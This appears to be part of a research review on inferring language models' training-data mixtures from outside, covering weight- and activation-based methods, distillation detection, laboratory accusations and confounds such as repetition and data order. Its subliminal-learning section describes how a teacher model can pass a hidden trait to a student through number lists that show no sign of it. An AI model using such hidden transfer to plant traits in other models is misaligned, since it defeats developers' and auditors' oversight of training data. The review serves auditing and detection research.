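Either type of defence made counting the output useless, but estimates from word frequencies were still better than a blind guess. On new prompts, the frequency of "her" still had a correlation above 0.9 with the true share of women, so an investigator who trained reference models with the same defence might recover more of the accuracy.

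The experiment shows that the proportions in a model's output can change a lot even though the finetuning data stays the same. Chatbot developers routinely use preference training for other reasons, such as making answers more helpful. The experiment doesn't show how much this distorts an estimate, because its rewards depended directly on the patient's gender.

### WARP: from changed weights to shares

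Investigators who have the weights from before and after finetuning don't need to generate text. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from a different group, estimates each domain's share of the data from the direction in which finetuning moved the weights. The idea is that a domain with a large share should have pulled the weights more strongly in that direction.

The method needs a few labelled examples from every domain. It has three stages:

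1. Construct 15 intermediate models between the base weights and the finetuned weights. In the simplest version, each is a weighted average, θₜ = (1 − a)θ_base + aθ_finetuned, with a between 0 and 1.
2. At each intermediate model, compute the gradient g of the loss on every labelled example. The negative gradient is the change in the weights that would reduce the loss fastest. Project it on v, the direction from the intermediate model to the finetuned one, to get the score −g·v/‖v‖. Rescale the scores at each step to run from 0 to 1 and average them within each domain.
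3. Convert the resulting table, with one row for each domain and 15 columns, to shares. The version without training averages each row and applies a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one. The trained version uses a small neural network that has learned the conversion from reference models with known mixtures.

Each score is the rate at which the loss on an example falls as the weights move towards their final values. If the path is straight, the average rate multiplied by the length of the path is approximately the total fall in loss between the base model and the finetuned one. Huang, Goyal and colleagues use this total fall, a familiar membership score, in their baseline, which counts the examples in each domain whose loss fell by more than a threshold. The untrained version of WARP therefore starts from almost the same information as that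 baseline and differs mainly in how it rescales the scores and converts them to shares.

### WARP's measured error

To test the method, Huang, Goyal and colleagues used four labelled text collections and treated the classes of each one as domains. In AG News, for example, the domains are four topics. They drew 40 mixtures for each collection and finetuned BERT and GPT-2-small, two small and old language models, on 5,000 examples of each mixture. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The WARP rows use whichever way of constructing the intermediate models had the lowest average error:

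| Method | SNLI (3 classes) | AG News (4) | Yelp (5) | Yahoo (10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 22.0 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 6.9 | 15.4 |
| BERT: membership counts | 7.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| BERT: WARP, untrained | 9.1 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 |
| BERT: WARP, trained | 8.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2: membership counts | 21.4 | 20.0 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-2: WARP, untrained | 13.8 | 17.5 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 12.7 |
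| GPT-2: WARP, trained | 10.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 10.4 |

The trained version has the lowest average error for both models, 4.6 points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. (The abstract of *WARP* on the conference website gives 4.8 and 11.7.) The trained version clearly extracts information about the mixture from the weights, but membership counts do better on two of the four collections for each model (SNLI and Yahoo for BERT, Yelp and Yahoo for GPT-2).

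The paper's text also states that the untrained version outperforms all the baselines, but in its table the untrained version has a higher average error for BERT than membership counts do (8.6 points versus 6.3).

Yahoo has ten domains, so it has little weight in these averages of MAE. On BERT, the average overlap accuracy is 88.6% for trained WARP, 85.4% for membership counts and 64.9% for equal shares. On GPT-2, it is 74.2% for trained WARP and 68.9% for membership counts. Trained WARP is therefore better than membership counts by only three to five points.

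The comparison also favours WARP in one respect, because its trained version learned from 32 reference models for each collection, whereas the membership counts used none. A fairer test would train the same small network on each domain's average fall in loss. But the comparison favours the membership counts in another respect, because Huang, Goyal and colleagues chose the membership threshold that gave the best detection accuracy. An outsider could do that only with examples whose membership was already known.

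Surprisingly, the constructed path worked better than the real one. The trained version's average error on BERT was 4.6 points with the constructed path and 7.4 points with intermediate models saved during finetuning. Huang, Goyal and colleagues attribute this to noise in real training. If they are right, investigators can estimate the mixture just as well when a developer keeps the intermediate models private.

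The method was less robust to the length of training than the paper suggests. For GPT-2 on AG News, the trained version had errors of 13.0, 14.7 and 12.4 points after 9, 12 and 18 passes over the data, all below the 17.9 points from guessing equal shares without looking at the model. The untrained version had errors of 17.5, 18.3 and 19.3 points, so it did worse than that guess after the two longer runs.

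Using classes as domains probably made the task easier. A classifier trained mostly on sports articles learns to predict "sports" more often, so the share of each class directly affects the model's predictions. Domains such as code, dialogue and medical text have no corresponding output label. Huang, Goyal and colleagues leave larger models, dozens of domains and training in several stages to future work.

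### Finding text with the same effect

Weight differences can also guide a search for substitute data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches a large public collection for a small subset that would move the base model towards the finetuned one. For classification tasks, the finetuned model first labels every text. The method then computes a gradient for each text and picks texts one at a time so that their combined gradient points along the difference in weights. Picking the texts whose individual gradients best match that difference works badly because many of them are nearly identical.

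The test of success is how well a new model performs after training on the selected texts. These are the accuracies with 1,000 texts chosen from 10,000 Wikipedia passages:

| Task | Random texts | Selected texts | True finetuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative) | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

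The selected texts were much more useful than random ones, but hardly more similar to the true data. Morris and colleagues measured similarity as a distance between the meanings of the two sets of texts. For AG News, selection reduced the distance from 1.11 to 1.07, while replacing all the selected texts with true examples would have reduced it to about 0.69. A passage about a football club can teach a model to recognise sports news without resembling anything in the finetuning data.

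For models finetuned to continue web text, the measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, the selected texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the true data. With the 1-billion-parameter version, the selected texts gave 2.61 and choosing the most predictable texts gave 2.63, so using the difference in weights added almost nothing.

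The method doesn't estimate each domain's share of the finetuning data, and counting the selected texts by domain would not be a reliable way to do so. One text with a large gradient can move the weights as far as several texts with small gradients, so a domain's share of the selected texts may be very different from its share of the finetuning data.

### Reading the subject from activations

Naming the subject requires even less information about the data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They ran the original and finetuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the finetuning, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

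These average differences contained readable traces of the finetuning data. One technique translates a difference into the words most closely associated with it. Another magnifies the difference and adds it to the finetuned model's activations while the model generates text. For example, when this was done to a model finetuned on false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake recipes.

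Minder and colleagues gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned in finetuning. GPT-5 could also send each model five prompts. It identified the broad subject for 91% of the models, but for only 39% without the activation results, even with 50 prompts. With the activation results, it gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without them.

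But nearly all the data in these experiments concerned a single subject, and the traces faded quickly when other data was mixed in. When Minder and colleagues added 4,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 documents about a false fact, the traces weakened substantially. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer identify the subject reliably. Broad finetuning, such as the kind used to produce a chatbot, left little or no detectable trace.

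The method therefore works best when the finetuning data is barely mixed. Since traces fade as other data is mixed in, we might be able to estimate a dataset's share by comparing the strength of its trace with the strength in reference models trained on known mixtures. However, the traces also weakened when Minder and colleagues used fewer documents without mixing in anything else, so a weak trace could mean that the documents were a small share of a large dataset or all of a small one.

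### Missing base models and missing candidate data

WARP and the method of Morris and colleagues both need the model from before finetuning, because they use the difference between two sets of weights. An earlier version of that model may be a usable substitute for identifying the subject of the finetuning data. When Minder and colleagues compared ten narrowly finetuned chat models with their pretrained base models instead of the original chat models, GPT-5 identified the subject about equally well. The substitution is riskier for estimating shares, because the difference in weights would then include everything the model learned in becoming a chatbot, and WARP would have to divide that change among the listed domains too.

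Not knowing the developer's training settings seems to matter less. Morris and colleagues varied the optimizer used both in the original finetuning and in the test of the selected texts. The selected texts gave perplexities between 1.97 and 2.73, while random texts gave at least 3.39.

A search can fail if the candidate data is unsuitable. For DBpedia, Morris and colleagues reached 60.3% accuracy when the candidates came from DBpedia itself and 59.4% when they came from Wikipedia. With film reviews as candidates, accuracy fell to 11.3%, slightly above the 7% expected from guessing among 14 categories. An investigator would notice this failure because the new model would perform badly. With WARP, they would have no similar sign that a domain was missing from their list, because the estimated shares would still add up to 100%.

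Reference models have the strictest requirement, which is that the investigator's data should match the developer's in everything except the proportion being estimated. Huang and colleagues met this condition for gender by splitting one collection of conversations between the target models and the reference models. Even though they had the full dataset, they did not try the word-frequency method on the three diagnoses because they considered it too hard to build a collection that matched on all of them.

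## Detecting finetuning on another model's outputs

Some finetuning data is text that another model wrote. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but some forbid competitors from distilling their models. An outsider who suspects distillation can check the student's text for patterns typical of the teacher.

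### Recognisable habits

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, showed how distinctive these habits are. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, then trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. On new answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time. They also altered the answers to find out what the classifier relied on:

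| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 20.0% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote a text. GPT-4o often uses "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often uses "according to" and "based on". But identification keeps most of its accuracy after the text is translated, so the models also differ in what content they include.

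A student acquires these habits because finetuning trains it to predict the teacher's text. If the teacher starts a fifth of its answers with "Certainly", the student's loss is lowest when it does the same. Sun and colleagues finetuned two copies of the same Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o

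The simplest test for distillation looks for two models that a classifier can't separate:

1. Send the same prompts to several models.
2. For each pair of models, train a classifier on some of the answers to tell which model wrote them.
3. Measure its error on the remaining answers. Guessing gives 50%.
4. Look for pairs with an unusually high error.

Mansour and Heckel, who had traced base models to their pretraining datasets in a similar way, applied this test to seven chat models. They used prompts from OpenHermes 2.5, a public finetuning dataset, with 10,000 training answers and 400 test answers from each model. Their small classifier separated 20 of the 21 pairs fairly well, but its error on DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o was 48.7%. With 800 test answers for the pair, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so this result is consistent with guessing. A much stronger classifier, built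 from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reduced the error to 30%, so the two models' answers do differ, but much less than those of the other pairs.

The similarity also depends heavily on the prompts. Mansour and Heckel found the two models much easier to separate on prompts from two other finetuning datasets, Alpaca and UltraChat. Sun and colleagues used the same type of strong classifier on the two models' responses to UltraChat prompts, and its error was only 2.8%. Mansour and Heckel suggest that DeepSeek's finetuning data included GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts.

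To check that distillation can have this effect, they finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 OpenHermes prompts. This made Qwen more like GPT-4o, and the strong classifier's accuracy at separating the two on other OpenHermes prompts fell from 97.4% to 79.8%. But the classifier's error was 20.2% for this known student, compared with 30% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 might have trained on more of GPT-4o's answers, it might imitate better because it is far larger, or its similarity to GPT-4o might have another cause.

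### Other explanations

Two models can resemble each other because both learned from a third. Sun and colleagues finetuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT-written dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. By this measure, Llama and Gemma were more alike than DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, although neither had learned from the other. In DeepSeek's case, the third source could be OpenHermes, whose synthetic answers anyone can download. If an older OpenAI model wrote many of them, DeepSeek could have picked up OpenAI's style without querying GPT-4o.

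Chatbot answers are also all over the web, so a developer can collect them by accident. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, measured how often adversarial prompts could make a model claim to be a different company's model. The rate was 20.8% for a Qwen 2.5 base model and 0.1% for its finetuned version. For the largest Llama 3.1 model they tested, the rate was 28.8% for the base model and 8.2% for the finetuned version. They conclude that base models show more distillation. A simpler explanation is that base models learn other chatbots' names from web pages, and finetuning then teaches them their own. If so, the low rates for Claude and Gemini may only mean that their developers trained them thoroughly to identify themselves correctly.

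Developers' guidelines are a third possibility. If two companies ask their human raters to prefer polite, thorough answers with clear headings, their models will drift towards the same style even if neither is trained on the other's outputs.

Comparing results across prompts helps distinguish these explanations. Web text and similar guidelines should make two models alike on most prompts, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were easy to tell apart on UltraChat. That points to finetuning data related to OpenHermes, but doesn't show whether DeepSeek got the answers from GPT-4o or from the public dataset.

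Finding the model that a suspect model most resembles is even weaker evidence. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which model wrote an answer, leaving one model out each time, then tested them on that model's answers. With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, but it had to choose one of the models it was trained on. With GPT-4o left out, it attributed 55.9% of GPT-4o's answers to Phi-4, which Microsoft released later and trained on a lot of synthetic data. GPT-4o can't have been trained on the outputs of a model that didn't exist yet, so resemblance doesn't show which model was trained on the other's outputs.

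### Tests with measured false positives

An accusation of distillation needs a known false positive rate, and early methods didn't provide one. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 students on the outputs of five possible teachers. Identifying the teacher by how similar its text was to the student's barely beat chance. A classifier based on common sequences of parts of speech, such as adjective–noun–preposition–noun, picked the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the classifier always picks one of the five, even if the student had a different teacher or none.

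Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to public prompts and measure how much lower the suspect's loss on those answers is than the earlier version's. The candidate with the largest drop is the likely teacher. They claim distillation only if the gap between the largest and second-largest drops is significantly above a threshold on two sets of prompts.

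The method identified the right teacher for all 19 students trained for the study, and one student's teacher was identifiable after just 32 training examples. When the method used only the suspect's loss, without the earlier version, it never identified two of the three teachers. The full method also chose the right teacher from ten candidates for seven publicly released models. But DeepSeek-R1 had taught all seven, so always answering "DeepSeek-R1" would have scored just as well.

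The results for claiming distillation were less clear:

| Test | Distillation detected | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| New student, familiar teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| New teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Released students of DeepSeek-R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

Zero false detections in 19 tests is still compatible with a true rate of about 15%, and the rate was 26% when the threshold came from other teachers' students. These figures also don't measure the most important error, which is flagging a developer who never distilled anything. Rawat and colleagues created the negative cases by removing the true teacher from the list of candidates, so every suspect was still a distilled model, and the table shows only how often the test identifies the wrong teacher.

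A separate test for OpenAI's o1, which uses unusual Unicode characters, included nine models that were presumably not finetuned on o1's outputs. Three of the nine showed a statistically significant trace of o1, though it was smaller than the trace in any model that was finetuned on them.

The main method also depends on seeing the teacher's reasoning, the long working that some models write before they answer. When Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, they identified none of its students. Many closed models hide their reasoning or show only a summary. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, the highest-ranked candidate teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, but the only earlier OpenAI model available to compare was the very old GPT-2 XL. Rawat and colleagues call this result highly uncertain.

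Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, use reference models to get a proper p-value. They trained 50 models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers to the same questions, then measured how well each predicted the teacher's reasoning. A single question gave only weak evidence, with an AUC of 0.67, but combining the evidence from 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. The test identified every distilled suspect at a false positive rate of about 2%, the lowest that 50 reference models can establish.

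That rate holds only if an innocent suspect resembles the 50 innocent reference models, none of which had learned reasoning from a teacher. A suspect that learned to reason from its own developer's models, or from another teacher, might also predict this teacher's reasoning unusually well, and Chen and Du didn't test such a model. The investigator also needs the questions the suspect's developer sent to the teacher, which usually only the teacher's owner has.

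A teacher's owner can get a more dependable false positive rate by watermarking the model's word choices before anyone copies its answers. *Watermark Basins* (2026) checked such a test with 100 secret keys on models that had not learned from the protected teacher, and the false positive rate matched the chosen threshold. As with marker texts, the guarantee comes from the owner's random choice and covers only marked answers.

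### From a yes or no to a share

None of these tests estimates what share of the finetuning data came from the teacher. Lee and colleagues score the "degree" of distillation from 1 to 5, based on how closely a model's answers resemble GPT-4o's. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Llama 3.1 scored 3.63. But the score also reflects how long a model trained. When they finetuned a Qwen model on one of their evaluation sets, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three passes over the same data.

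A classifier's error is no better as a measure of the share. Suppose a fraction κ of one model's answers follow exactly the same distribution as the other model's. No classifier can separate those answers, so its error must be at least κ/2, which means that κ can't exceed twice the error. Apart from sampling noise, the published errors therefore set these limits:

| Pair | Error | Most answers that could match | True share of the latest finetuning data |
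|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen finetuned on GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o | 20.2% | 40% | 100% |
| Llama and Gemma, both finetuned on ChatGPT's dialogues | 40.2% | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, OpenHermes prompts | 30% | 60% | Unknown |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, UltraChat prompts | 2.8% | 6% | Unknown |

The last column gives the share of one model's training data that the other model in the pair wrote. The limit is lower for the pair with a share of 100% than for the pair with a share of zero. Resemblance between answers is therefore a very poor guide to how much one model trained on the other's text, and we can't infer DeepSeek-V3's share from its two limits.

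Reference models with known shares of teacher text might do better. In one experiment, *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) trained models on random proportions of real and synthetic text, but used them only to test whether a model had trained on any synthetic text. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tests whether a particular question was in a distillation set, with an AUC of 0.855 on one dataset. An investigator who knew the test's error rates could correct the count of detected questions, as DUCI does. This would estimate how much of a known question set the developer used, but not that set's share of all the finetuning data.

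### What laboratories have alleged

Journalists were asking whether DeepSeek had copied ChatGPT as early as January 2025. The accusations became much more specific in 2026:

- **February:** Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo the same month, according to a Reuters report that Rawat and colleagues cite.
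- **June:** Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, in a letter that Reuters saw. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote a Chinese expert who dismissed the claims as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry.
- **September:** US agencies accused six Chinese companies, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic named seven laboratories and described one campaign of 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). At the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports the accusation but no evidence for it.

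Where accusers have publicly described their evidence, it consists mainly of account records. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, write that companies detect distillation mostly from request metadata, linked IP addresses and similar clues, not from the suspected student's behaviour. Outsiders don't have these records, so they can't check the claims.

Unlike a model's behaviour, account records can show that someone collected another model's answers, but they don't show what the collector did with them. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 16 billion tokens. That is about 0.1% of a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens, but it could be most of a finetuning set. Records can also miss some distillation, because ClawBeat reports that some developers bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers and so would not have needed accounts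 of their own.

### Subliminal learning

A student can also acquire a trait from data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
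3. Finetune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers "cat". In Nief and colleagues' own experiments, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before finetuning. After finetuning, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with Qwen's standard opening instruction and 97.9% with one that told it that it was ChatGPT. One explanation they cite is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so making certain numbers more likely also makes an unrelated word more likely.

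The effect can be fragile. When Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in finetuning, the 50.4% figure fell to 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found subliminal learning in base models without LoRA.

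Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model, and most later results agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none in 1,000. However, the base-model experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found transfer between models that shared neither their starting weights nor their pretraining data. A shared base model therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not strictly required.

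Through subliminal learning, a model can pick up a trait that its finetuning data never mentions. An investigator who noticed that a finetuned model kept mentioning cats would probably conclude that its finetuning data contained a lot of text about cats, even if it contained none. The same mistake is possible with skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) took a version of a Qwen model that was very good at counting letters and finetuned the original model on that version's answers to unrelated instructions. The student got better at counting letters, while a control student trained on the original model's answers did not. A Nemotron student showed no clear improvement, with 9.5% accuracy against 9.3% for its control. The risk of a wrong inference is therefore greatest when a developer finetunes a model on text from another version of the same model, which is a common way to produce training data.

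## Why different training mixtures can look alike from outside

A model's behaviour depends on much more than the shares of its training data. Write what an outsider can observe as

B = f(k, s),

where k is the training mixture and s is the rest of the recipe: the order of the data, the number of passes over each dataset, the filtering, the learning rate (the size of each training step), the size of the model and any later training. The outsider sees B and wants k.

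If two training recipes with different mixtures produce models that behave identically, any estimator based on behaviour must give the same answer for both. Its error for at least one of them is therefore at least half the difference between the mixtures. For example, if a model trained on 10% code behaves identically to one trained on 40% code, the estimated share of code will be off by at least 15 percentage points for at least one of them, however much text the investigator generates.

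The reverse also happens, and the results of Luo and colleagues contain a good example. Three of the models they tested had all learned from the Pile, so the true shares were the same:

| Source | True share | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-12B | GPT-Neo-2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 34.1% | 53.2% | 48.7% | 60.5% |
| PubMed Central | 16.7% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| arXiv | 10.4% | 6.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
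| GitHub | 8.8% | 17.1% | 18.2% | 4.2% |

Over all 17 sources, the estimates for the two Pythia models differ by 7 points (half the sum of the absolute differences). The estimates for Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which are nearly the same size, differ by 18 points. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain the 13-point gap in GitHub, which would be about five standard errors even with only 300 texts from each model. An auditor comparing these estimates would conclude that GPT-Neo's developers had used a quarter as much code as Pythia's, when both had used the same dataset.

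### Repetition

Each source's share of the training mixture includes repeats, so a 5% share of a trillion-token run could be 50 billion tokens used once or 5 billion used ten times. These two cases can be told apart from outside only if the resulting models behave differently.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared the value of repeated and fresh tokens in web text. Chai and Xiong trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared each with a model of the same size trained on fresh data. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when the run was short for the size of the model, and after about ten when it was long.

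They also found a formula for the extra loss that repetition causes, in bits per byte of text:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × parameters/U, R is the number of passes and U is the number of distinct tokens.

If a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens by going through 250 billion distinct tokens four times, z is 0.084 and the extra loss is about 0.0014 bits per byte. That is below the 0.002 that Chai and Xiong treat as the smallest difference they can resolve. Ten passes over 100 billion tokens would add about 0.012. This extrapolates far beyond the models Chai and Xiong tested, but it suggests that a tenfold difference in the amount of distinct text could change the loss very little. An outsider also has no copy of the model trained on fresh data to compare with.

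Methods that judge a dataset's share by its effect on the loss can also be misled by repetition. Suppose a developer trains on 10 billion tokens ten times, and each repeat is worth half as much as fresh text. The dataset then has the same effect as 10 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 billion fresh tokens, although it supplied 100 billion tokens of training. There is no standard factor for converting between the two figures, because the value of a repeat depends on the rest of the training recipe. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that this value grows with the size of the dataset. It also depends on the type of text. When Chai and Xiong trained small models for 16 passes on one source at a time, the loss on GitHub ended 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books never rose. In finetuning, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026)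 found that many passes over a few examples can beat one pass over a larger set, so a strong effect doesn't imply a large dataset.

Membership tests rely on the gap between a model's loss on training text and its loss on other text. They work better on repeated text, but the gap depends on when the repeats occur. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens for the same number of passes, either spreading the repeats out or repeating each block of data many times in a row. Consecutive repeats raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte and nearly eliminated the gap. An investigator testing such a model could mistake heavily repeated text for text the developer never used.

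### Order and the learning rate

Developers often change the mixture during a run. In Chen and colleagues' list of temperature settings for several multilingual models, mmBERT's temperature rises from 1.43 to 2.00 and then to 3.33. A language with 10% of the text in a two-language corpus would get 18%, then 25%, then 34% of the training. If the stages were equally long, its total share would be 26%, almost the same as the 25% it would get at a constant temperature of 2.00.

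Large English-centred models now commonly finish pretraining with a stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller amount of carefully selected data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the open model Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, followed by 150 billion tokens of mid-training and training on long documents. Mid-training was 100 billion of these. The composition table in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes five synthetic mathematics datasets that make up 19% of the mid-training tokens. They are only 0.3% of the tokens from all these stages. An estimator that mainly detected mid-training data would therefore be very wrong about the overall mixture, even if it measured that data perfectly.

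A short final stage of training can change a model a lot. *How2Everything* (2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on writing instructions for everyday tasks. The score rose from 7.7 to 10.4 over the last 60% of ordinary pretraining. Mid-training then raised it to 22.3. Mid-training used different, selected data as well as coming later, so the jump doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

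Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, isolated the effect of data order. They trained ten models with 610 million parameters on the same 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a code-rich blend, varying only which tenth of the run contained the blend. The models ended with different losses on code-rich text despite having the same training mixture.

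The last data don't always count most. AdamW, the usual training algorithm, produces final weights that are a weighted average of the updates from every step. The update at step i has the weight

cᵢ = ηᵢλ(1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ),

where η is the learning rate at each step, T is the last step and λ is the strength of weight decay. Suppose 1/(ηλ), at the highest learning rate, is 30% of the number of steps. If the rate stays constant, the last tenth of the data gets 29% of the total weight. If the rate falls steadily to zero, it gets 2%. These figures understate how much early data fades, because later changes to the model also make early updates less useful. Bergsma and colleagues add a correction for this and can then predict which data the final model retains best. In one of their runs, the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of the steps, and the best place for the code-rich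 blend was before the drop.

The learning-rate schedule can reverse the effect of data order. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes models pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then trained on 21 billion more. In one set of runs, a tenth of the later tokens, just under 1% of the total, came from a mathematics dataset. Mixing the mathematics with web text over a longer period gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end when the learning rate fell throughout the later phase, but a higher loss when the rate was constant. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) similarly reports that more curated data in the last 10% of training helped under one learning-rate schedule and slightly hurt under another.

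The order of examples during finetuning can also change a model's behaviour. In *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), models trained on the same examples in different orders. For one pair of datasets, putting the more helpful one last raised the score on a target task by 7.75 percentage points compared with shuffling them. The method being tested could not generally predict the effect of order on other pairs, so an investigator couldn't use it to correct an estimate of the training mixture for order.

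Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report that models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at English than models that started with English. But the models that started with English also had mostly English in the second half, so they saw much more English in total, which weakens the result as evidence about order.

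The order of training data leaves traces in a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows that language models memorise more of the data they saw late in training, and that generated text can reveal this. *Fresh in memory* (2025) finetuned a model on six datasets in sequence, then trained a simple classifier on its internal activations to tell the subjects of the first dataset from those of the last. The classifier was more than 90% accurate on synthetic data. After 30 further passes over all six datasets mixed together, it was still about 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. But investigators need to know some of the training data to use either trace.

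### Training after pretraining

Reinforcement learning, which rewards some of a model's outputs over others, can make very different models produce the same mix of text. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Ideally, each text's new probability is then its starting probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the penalty's strength, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A domain's new share is proportional to its old share times its average multiplier. If 10% of a model's output is code at the start, and the average multiplier is six for code and one for everything else, the new share of code is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. A model that started with 40% code and had no such reward would produce the same share.

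*Echo Chamber* (2025) comes close to demonstrating that different training mixtures can look alike from outside. The experimenters pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures that included mathematics datasets with different answer formats, then used reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics problems. For every mixture they tried, the model soon produced almost all its answers in the format of a single dataset. Counting formats would then suggest that the developer had used only that dataset. A stronger penalty for departing from the pretrained model preserved some of the other formats. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a less extreme outcome, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to choose among the strategies in its pretraining data according to the problem.

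Ordinary chat models also lose much of the variety in their answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions, sampling ten answers to each question at temperature 1. The ten answers fell into an average of 9.3 groups of similar wording for the base model and 3.6 for the chat model. All ten were alike on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the chat model.

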